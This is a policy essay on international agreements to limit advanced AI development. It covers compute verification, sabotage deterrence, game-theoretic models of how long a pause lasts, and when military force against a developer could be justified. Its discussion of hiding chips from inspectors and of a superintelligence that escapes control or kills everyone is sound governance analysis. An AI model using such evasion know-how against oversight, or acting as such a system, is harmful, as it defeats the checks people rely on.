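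The draft's sponsors don't claim that governments are ready to sign it. They describe one possible path that starts with declarations, a secure channel between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The two sides would later negotiate limits and test ways to check compliance.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a different route, called Plan A. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to superintelligence. In the new scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

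Under Plan A, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries would track 98.5% of AI chips through audited data centres called "whitesites". They would let AI advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s with models about as able as human geniuses, while researchers worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. After the pause, the two countries would deploy millions of these models. The plan allows one or two years to develop the verification technology and assumes it will be about ten years before anyone can build untrackable compute.

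Enforcement depends heavily on where the computers are. Each power would install monitoring devices in the other's facilities and keep its own newest machines where the other could reach them. A state that withdrew would risk losing the hardware it needed to benefit from leaving. This resembles an exchange of hostages, whereas in the case of Carthage and Rome, only Carthage gave hostages.

Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* describes the plan's central claim as that governance must become a compute treaty and can't rest on companies' voluntary promises. The MIRI draft shares this premise. The two plans differ over when to stop. Plan A would get far more benefit from AI before its pause, and its models might help with alignment research. But Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once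 such a system exists, inspectors also have to control how people use it, which is much harder than checking that nobody trains it.

A target of tracking 98.5% of AI chips also leaves many untracked. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s (an illustrative figure), 300,000 would be untracked. Meta used about 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The risk depends on whether one group could gather enough of the untracked chips in one place, or link them together, without anyone noticing.

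### How inspectors would check

Most verification proposals start with chips, because they are expensive, specialised and hard to make. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines for the most demanding step in making them. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory. To account for chips already sold, they would compare sales records with the chips they found in data centres.

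Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assessed how ready the main methods were:

| Method | What it would check | Readiness in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Usable at once, given access |
| Chips report their location by exchanging timed signals with known servers | Rough location, without a visit | Needs chips that resist tampering |
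| Inspectors rerun a sample of declared work | Records of chip use are true | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Chips can run models but can't efficiently train large ones | Needs minor changes to existing technology, and access |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | What the chip is doing, without revealing secrets | One version possibly under two years away |
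| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Well-established practice |

Power use helps inspectors find large sites. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 need 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company. A thousand need less than one megawatt, no more than a large office building might use. Power readings are also a poor guide to what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to use them to tell forbidden training from permitted work if a government were trying to disguise the training.

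Forbidden training could also be spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of about 5,000 chips each could work together on one large run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. This is one reason they would rather track chips than search for secret buildings.

A data centre would have to account for all of its chips' working hours, leaving too few unexplained hours for a banned training run. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material in a similar way, but evidence of how chips were used is easier to fake, because the same chips can serve customers and train a banned model.

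Whistleblowers can reveal what these measurements would miss. The MIRI draft bans retaliation against them, cancels any contract that would silence them and offers them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so a large secret project would probably need people whom foreign intelligence services already know about. A handful of researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

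Verification is possible now only if governments accept a lot of intrusion. Scher and Thiergart are cautiously optimistic, since on-site inspectors can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, but they say most of the methods they studied need years of development. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that traditional arms control suits AI badly and proposes alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

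Old chips could also cause the problem that missing records caused in Iraq. If sales records show a million chips and inspectors find 985,000, the rest may be broken, in smugglers' hands or training a secret model, and an honest government might be unable to prove which.

### Threatening force without an agreement

Other writers expect states to use force whether or not there is a treaty. The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They predict that if one power tries to dominate through AI, its rivals will fear for their survival and sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling training runs to bombing data centres. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after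 the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence.

Such a threat may deter a race, but it gives developers no agreed limit. Each side has to guess how much progress the other will tolerate, and no inspector can certify that it has stopped in time. A treaty could supply that limit, and the MIRI draft combines the two approaches by setting a limit and threatening sabotage if it is exceeded.

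The Center for a New American Security's report considers American choices if China gets close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI with human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. The report recommends an exercise to work out when and how Washington might "intervene to stop China from developing AGI". It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China develops AGI first, and setting up diplomatic channels with China about AI. The executive summary does not say that intervention should mean bombing, but at an online event about the report, the lead author, Jacob Stokes, discussed preparing for extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres.

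An opinion article in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, compared talk of using force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It acknowledged that Stokes had warned of escalation, but said such ideas could become policy because people move between think tanks like his and the government. It also argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. The article is not a statement of Chinese policy, and the newspaper tends to be combative. Still, a Chinese official who took the report seriously would have reason to hide data centres or move them underground, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

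### The case against enforcement by force

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, criticised mutual assured AI malfunction soon after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it, and questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The two threats do work differently, because a nuclear power promises to retaliate for an attack that everyone will see, while a government threatening sabotage has to act before anything has happened, on an estimate of how close its rival is to a capability that nobody has built.

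Mueller was also the lead author of *Striking First*, which doubted that strikes alone could end a nuclear threat for good. If AI is similar, a strike that obeyed the MIRI draft's rules would only delay the target's program. The length of the delay would depend on whether the target could replace its chips. A country that imports them might need years, while one with its own chip factories might need much less time. The target's engineers would probably survive, with their knowledge and a stronger motive to work in secret.

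In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China and Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded, and might believe they could keep the war limited. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that fear of such attacks will keep the peace, but Katzke and Futerman treat the risk of attack as a reason not to start the race.

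Some supporters of such agreements describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. For example, mutual restraint might be worth 4 to each state and a mutual race 2. If only one state races, it gets 3, because it may be attacked or lose control of its own system, and the other gets 0. With these values, holding back is the better choice for a state that sees more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will do the same. Inspectors who raise its confidence in the rival's restraint from 50% to 80% can therefore stop it from racing without threatening anyone.

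Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This seems too optimistic, at least for a project that shares data centres with ordinary services, because it is hard to tell what a chip is doing.

Their argument also depends on what each government believes about the danger. A government that is confident it can control superintelligence may value racing alone at 5. It will then race even if it is sure that its rival is holding back, and only a penalty can change its mind. Scher and colleagues defend their force clause for this case, as a way to deter governments that wrongly think a reckless project would benefit them. The clause would be easiest to use against a small state that imports its chips, but export controls might stop such a state anyway. Enforcing the limit against the United States or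 China would mean attacking a nuclear power.

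## Whether the case for attack holds against a developer bound by agreement

To justify attacking a developer that has accepted a limit, a government has to believe that AI would shift power enough to warrant a war, that the limit won't prevent this shift, that an attack would prevent it, and that no milder measure would. These beliefs are much easier to defend when the developer has broken its agreement than when it is complying.

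### How large a shift leaders expect

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked when the prospect of AGI might lead a state to attack. They drew on three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

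The final version is *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It names four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well the different kinds of preventive action would work
- how much they would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

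A treaty limit that works makes the expected shift in power smaller or slower. It may also make conflict seem less inevitable, because a rival that keeps an inconvenient promise for years looks less like a future enemy. But the treaty can make an attack more effective, because the attacker can use the list of declared data centres to choose targets.

According to Clark, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up.

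James Fearon, whose explanation of commitment problems underlies most of this subject, doubts that AI will transform the balance between nuclear powers. In the Perry World House volume, he argues that a strike to disarm a nuclear rival has to work almost perfectly the first time, and nobody can test it beforehand. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a city. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who control the weapons, though he suspects that nuclear deterrence would then be a minor worry. If he is right, a nuclear power has little reason to attack a rival just because it might get AGI first, though a state without nuclear weapons has less reason to be reassured.

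Forecasts in that volume also differ on how fast AI will progress. Miles Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller didn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years after that to absorb it.

But leaders act on what they believe, as Germany's did in 1914. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. The exercises can't show that the belief caused the recommendation, because people who favour aggressive measures may also be quicker to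 see a first-mover advantage.

China's leaders may not share this belief. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that today's language models will scale to superintelligence. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let American companies build superintelligence first and then copy them, in which case an attack would destroy what Beijing hoped to copy.

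These beliefs also affect whether a state would keep to a limit. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. Accelerating makes a country more likely to be first, but if either accelerates, both bear the same extra risk of catastrophe.

Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and that a careful country has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating one. If both are careful, each can expect 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 8, minus its expected loss from the shared risk. If that loss is 1, it gets 7, so both countries accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did. If the loss is 3, it gets 5, so two careful countries have no reason to accelerate. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate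 should still accelerate, so each needs a way to check on the other.

That game doesn't let either country attack. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) considered sabotage in a similar game between the United States and China. Cooperation produced the most economic growth, but in a single round each side's best policy was to sabotage the other. The rivalry became less stable when the game allowed for repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes.

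Abraham and colleagues found that repetition can help if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, careful development has a higher payoff in the meantime, and each side can detect and punish acceleration. In both papers, a serious enough shared danger can make cooperation possible. The payoffs are assumptions, so the results show which beliefs would support a limit, but not what either government believes.

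### How long a limit on AI can last

Even if both sides want a limit, it may weaken over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development by a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, and has fewer left to pick up as the gap closes.

In a simplified version of Gan's model, suppose the follower is 60 points behind and gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, as in the full model, rather than the six months its starting rate implies. It takes longer because the follower gains less from the leader as the gap narrows. Once it has closed half the gap, it gains only 4 points a month from the leader, and near the end it gains almost none.

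Now suppose that both countries pause under an agreement that lets them keep installing chips, and that compute doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more computers to cheat with. Its breakout time, the time it needs to catch up, is 12 months if it starts on the first day but only 5.74 months if both countries comply for two years first.

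Gan then asks how long both countries would prefer the agreement to a race. In his example, a pause that both keep is worth 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 1.0 to each. If one country cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. Compared with keeping the pause, a country therefore gains 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time. By the earlier inspection formula, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating.

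As the catch-up time falls, inspectors have less time in which to reach that 32%, so both countries have to pay for more monitoring:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost to each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
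| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9 the value of the pause falls to 1.0, the same as a race, and after that neither country will pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheating country to catch up before it ends. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.

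Other assumptions also affect how long the agreement lasts. It lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, which makes the pause more valuable, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, so an agreement between near equals needs cheaper monitoring from the first day.

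These numbers, including month 18.9, are illustrative rather than forecasts. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from work by the AI Futures Project and chose the payoffs himself. Being overtaken also might not be a disaster. If the follower in his model cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6.

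Still, it seems right that a fixed lead gives less time as computers become more plentiful. This is a problem for Plan A, whose pause would last about five years. One remedy is to limit how many chips each country may install, as well as how it uses them. The time would then shrink more slowly, but better algorithms would still let a country that cheated do more with the chips it had.

In Gan's model, countries never attack each other. When one catches the other cheating, it resumes development, and when the agreement's benefits no longer outweigh its drawbacks, both go back to racing. The running example shows how the same erosion could lead to war if attack were an option. Suppose a treaty was meant to hold the limited party's later chance of winning at 0.5, but better algorithms raise it to 0.65 without any breach of the rules. The best peace is then worth 1.25 to the enforcing party instead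 of 1.4, so attacking, which is worth 1.3, is again the better choice.

In that case the enforcing party would have a motive to attack but could not cite a breach. A better response is to revise the ceiling before the limited party's chance passes 0.6. The limited party has a reason to agree, since it does better under the original limit than in a war. Regular reviews would need to test what developers can build within the rules, because counting chips wouldn't reveal the change.

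### What an attack could achieve

In the Perry World House volume, Mueller's list of possible targets includes data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. An attacker could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that threats of a large-scale attack on a rival's AI development aren't believable. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each would also know too little about the other's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A treaty would help with the last two problems but wouldn't reduce the number of targets.

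Treaty inspections would give an attacker the best information about a developer that complies, which the attacker would have no reason to bomb. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but find it much harder to tell what is running inside. An honest developer would have declared its sites and let inspectors in, while a cheat would have hidden its most important work.

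Models are also easy to copy, since a finished model is a set of files that its owner can store in several countries. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an older forum post, notes that copying such software costs almost nothing and that outsiders may be unable to detect it, so a pact is hard to enforce. Bombing can destroy the chips a model runs on or interrupt its training, but it probably can't eliminate a finished model. An attacker would therefore want to strike before training ended, when it would have less evidence of what the model could do.

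An attack is also worth less if the target can rebuild. When the limited party's later chance of winning has drifted to 0.65, attacking is better than the best peace only if victory has at least a 90% chance of lasting, compared with 82% in the earlier case without any limit. The running example still overstates the value of attacking, because its winner takes the whole territory, whereas a strike on data centres takes nothing and only delays the target.

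A war with a nuclear power would also do the attacker far more damage than the 0.1 in the running example. If the damage were 1.5, attacking would be worth 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, which is worse than even a peace that gave the attacker nothing in either period.

Planners might hope to keep the war limited. If a limited war costs 0.1, a nuclear war costs 1.5 and the best peace is worth 1.25, attacking is better than peace only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 3.6%. A cost of 1.5 means nuclear war is only one and a half times as bad as losing the territory for one period. If nuclear war costs 15 instead, the chance has to be below about 0.3%.

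This calculation assumes that the attacker can tolerate the alternative to war. Governments that expect a rival's AI to end their existence as states may accept a much higher risk of nuclear war, so the decision to attack depends heavily on what they believe about the technology.

States can also make attacks less attractive by protecting their AI industries. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash suggest building dispersed and hardened data centres, so that AI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make resilience the centre of a strategy that neither tries to win the race nor limits its pace.

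Under a treaty, a developer that spread its chips across many hardened sites would be harder to inspect and might seem to be preparing to cheat. A compromise would be to keep the chips at a few declared, well-protected sites.

### Responses short of attack

An enforcing party that detects a breach has several options besides bombing. In the Perry World House volume, Brundage suggests tariffs, restrictions on financial transactions, visa bans and full trade embargoes. In extreme cases, he would also consider having a coalition threaten force. He distinguishes such threats from a pre-emptive strike because the target would have violated well-defined standards. He argues that pre-emptive strikes become likely partly because no such standards exist.

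Sanctions are relatively safe and easy to reverse, but they work slowly. Those on Iraq lasted more than a decade. If a cheat needs only six months to catch up, the threat of sanctions may deter it from starting, but imposing them afterward probably won't stop it. Sanctions also depend on trade that the enforcing party can withhold, so a country that imports its chips has much more to lose than one that makes its own.

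Sabotage is faster, and the saboteur can deny it. Mueller notes that covert attacks are hard to deter by threatening retaliation, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Under an agreement, this deniability could lead a company to blame a rival when an ordinary fault ruins a training run, or tempt a state to sabotage a competitor that had kept to the limit. An agreed way to disable chips would be less ambiguous, although a party could still misuse it.

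Resuming development has some advantages over attack. The enforcing party doesn't need to find the secret site, and resuming development is lawful under a treaty that binds both sides and allows suspension after a serious breach. In the running example, suppose that resuming development holds the cheat's later chance of winning at 0.5. The best peace is then worth 1.4 minus the cost of the extra development, so resuming development is better than attacking if that cost is less than 0.1.

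Resuming AI development might itself be catastrophic. Even if resuming caused no other losses, a 7% chance of losing everything would reduce its value to about 1.3, the same as attacking in the original example. But when the loss from war is 1.5, resuming is still far better than attacking.

Gan found that the danger of a race can also make the threat to resume it unbelievable. His main example assumes that a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, but simulating the scenario behind his model gives a figure of about 80%. When he used that higher figure, the leader preferred to keep waiting even after it caught the follower cheating. The threat became believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race more survivable, and the agreement was then workable for only about four months. A threat to race therefore works best when both governments think a race would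 be bad but survivable.

### When the developer is a company

Most of these arguments treat the developer as a state, but the leading American developers are companies. Commitment problems arise between states because no higher authority can enforce their promises. A government can usually enforce a company's promises, because it can inspect the company's premises, cut off its electricity, seize its chips and prosecute its managers.

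An international agreement would bind states, and each state would bind its companies by law. If foreign inspectors suspected a company of breaking the limit, they would first tell its host government. Officials with a court order can enter a building, copy records and turn off the machines within hours, without killing anyone. Unlike a missile strike, a search can also show whether the breach was deliberate.

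A strike on a company's data centre would be an attack on the country where it stands, whoever owned the machines. If an American company had rented space in a third country, the strike could bring both that country and the United States into the conflict. It would be very hard to justify while the host was willing to act against the company, because the attacker would have a peaceful remedy.

The case is harder when the host state won't act against the company. It may depend on the company for weapons or tax revenue, or it may secretly approve of the breach. Once it knows about the breach and refuses to stop it, the dispute is again between states, and the host has probably broken the agreement too.

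A host may also worry that restraining its own companies will help foreign ones. In Gan's simulation, a cap on monthly risk reduces the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if there is no rival. But if an unrestrained follower is racing, the same cap raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because both countries spend a long time near the most dangerous level of capability. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a government might enforce a limit only if it could see its rival enforcing one too.

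Foreign governments may also doubt that a company is private. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. The US government has since given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts for military AI. If a Chinese official already sees these companies as part of the state, a breach by one of them will look like American policy, even if Washington knew nothing about it. But Mueller thinks that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by an American company. That doubt might make them less afraid of the US government but also less willing to trust it to enforce a limit.

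### A leader that complies and stays ahead

An agreement that stops both sides where they are leaves one of them ahead. Even if the follower believes that the leader is complying, it may fear what the leader will do with its lead, or what will happen when the pause ends. Patell and Guest call the worst possibility "trampling", in which the United States uses powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't do this.

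They give two reasons why promises are hard to believe. First, a fine or a loss of reputation that would restrain the United States today might no longer do so once it is much stronger, because either could seem trivial beside what it would gain by dominating everyone else. Second, its intentions could change, either because voters elect a different government or because overwhelming power changes the people who hold it. Iran faced a version of this problem when it asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw from a restored nuclear deal.

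A public promise is therefore a weak reassurance. Domestic voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if the country benefited. Patell and Guest consider stronger measures, such as:

- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI systems behave
- designing hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities
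- changing who may use powerful AI inside the government and what approval they need
- taking steps in advance that would make trampling difficult or impossible

The last of these is the most convincing in principle, because rivals wouldn't need to trust American intentions, but some of the ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

But the United States may not need to remove all doubt. Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to trample others. The overall danger is 6%. If new safeguards reduce the last figure to 20%, the danger falls to 3%, which may be low enough that the rival no longer considers war. The safeguards also only have to reassure the rival until it catches up or finds another defence.

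Patell and Guest admit that reassurance is very difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will soon gain overwhelming power. In that case an agreement would probably have to narrow the gap, for example by letting the follower advance to the leader's level before both stop. But in Gan's model, more evenly matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating, so a concession that makes the follower feel safer can make the agreement harder to verify.

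While the treaty keeps the leader from extending its lead, the follower has only a weak reason to attack, because waiting leaves it no worse off. The danger comes shortly before the pause in development ends, when the leader is about to pull away. The parties could reduce this danger by agreeing early about how development will restart, including what each may do and how each can check that the others comply.

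### The case for keeping force as a last resort

The best argument for force comes from people who think that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. For them, responding to a breach by resuming development would only create a second path to the same disaster. Sanctions may take too long, and a cheat that expects to gain unlimited power may not care about trade. If the enforcing party has ruled out force, a determined cheat has little to fear. On this view, even a terrible war could be better than letting the breach succeed.

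A rough calculation with invented figures shows when a strike could be justified. Suppose a successful breach would bring a 40% chance of human extinction and a strike would halve that chance. If the enforcing party is certain of the breach, a strike reduces the chance of extinction by 20 percentage points. Suppose the strike also carries a 30% chance of nuclear war, which would be three-tenths as bad as extinction. The expected harm from the strike is then equivalent to a 9-point increase in the chance of extinction. On these figures, striking is justified if the enforcing party is more than 45% sure that the breach is real.

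If the target can rebuild in secret, so that a strike reduces the danger by only a quarter, the enforcing party has to be more than 90% sure that there has been a breach. If the enforcing party could disable the chips remotely with the same effect and a smaller risk of nuclear war, it should do that instead. The case for force therefore depends on strong evidence of a breach, a strike with a lasting effect, and the failure of every less dangerous option.

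Supporters of force can reply that the threat has to exist before a breach, since its purpose is to make an attack unnecessary. That is a good reason not to rule force out in advance. But the threat is least believable where the other remedies are weakest. China or the United States could withstand an embargo longer than a small state could, and could also retaliate with nuclear weapons if attacked.

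Believing that superintelligence would kill everyone is also in some tension with expecting a state to build it for advantage. A government that understood the danger would have its own reason to comply, so evidence about the danger could prevent breaches without any threat of attack. A government that didn't believe in the danger would see a strike as simple aggression and might retaliate.

Even if the case for attack justifies force against a proven breach, it doesn't justify attacking a developer that is complying. When the chance of a breach is close to zero, a strike prevents almost nothing and still risks a nuclear war. It would also show every other developer that accepting inspections won't protect them from attack. A government should instead ask for a tighter limit if it fears the current one is too loose, or for wider inspections if it fears hidden work.
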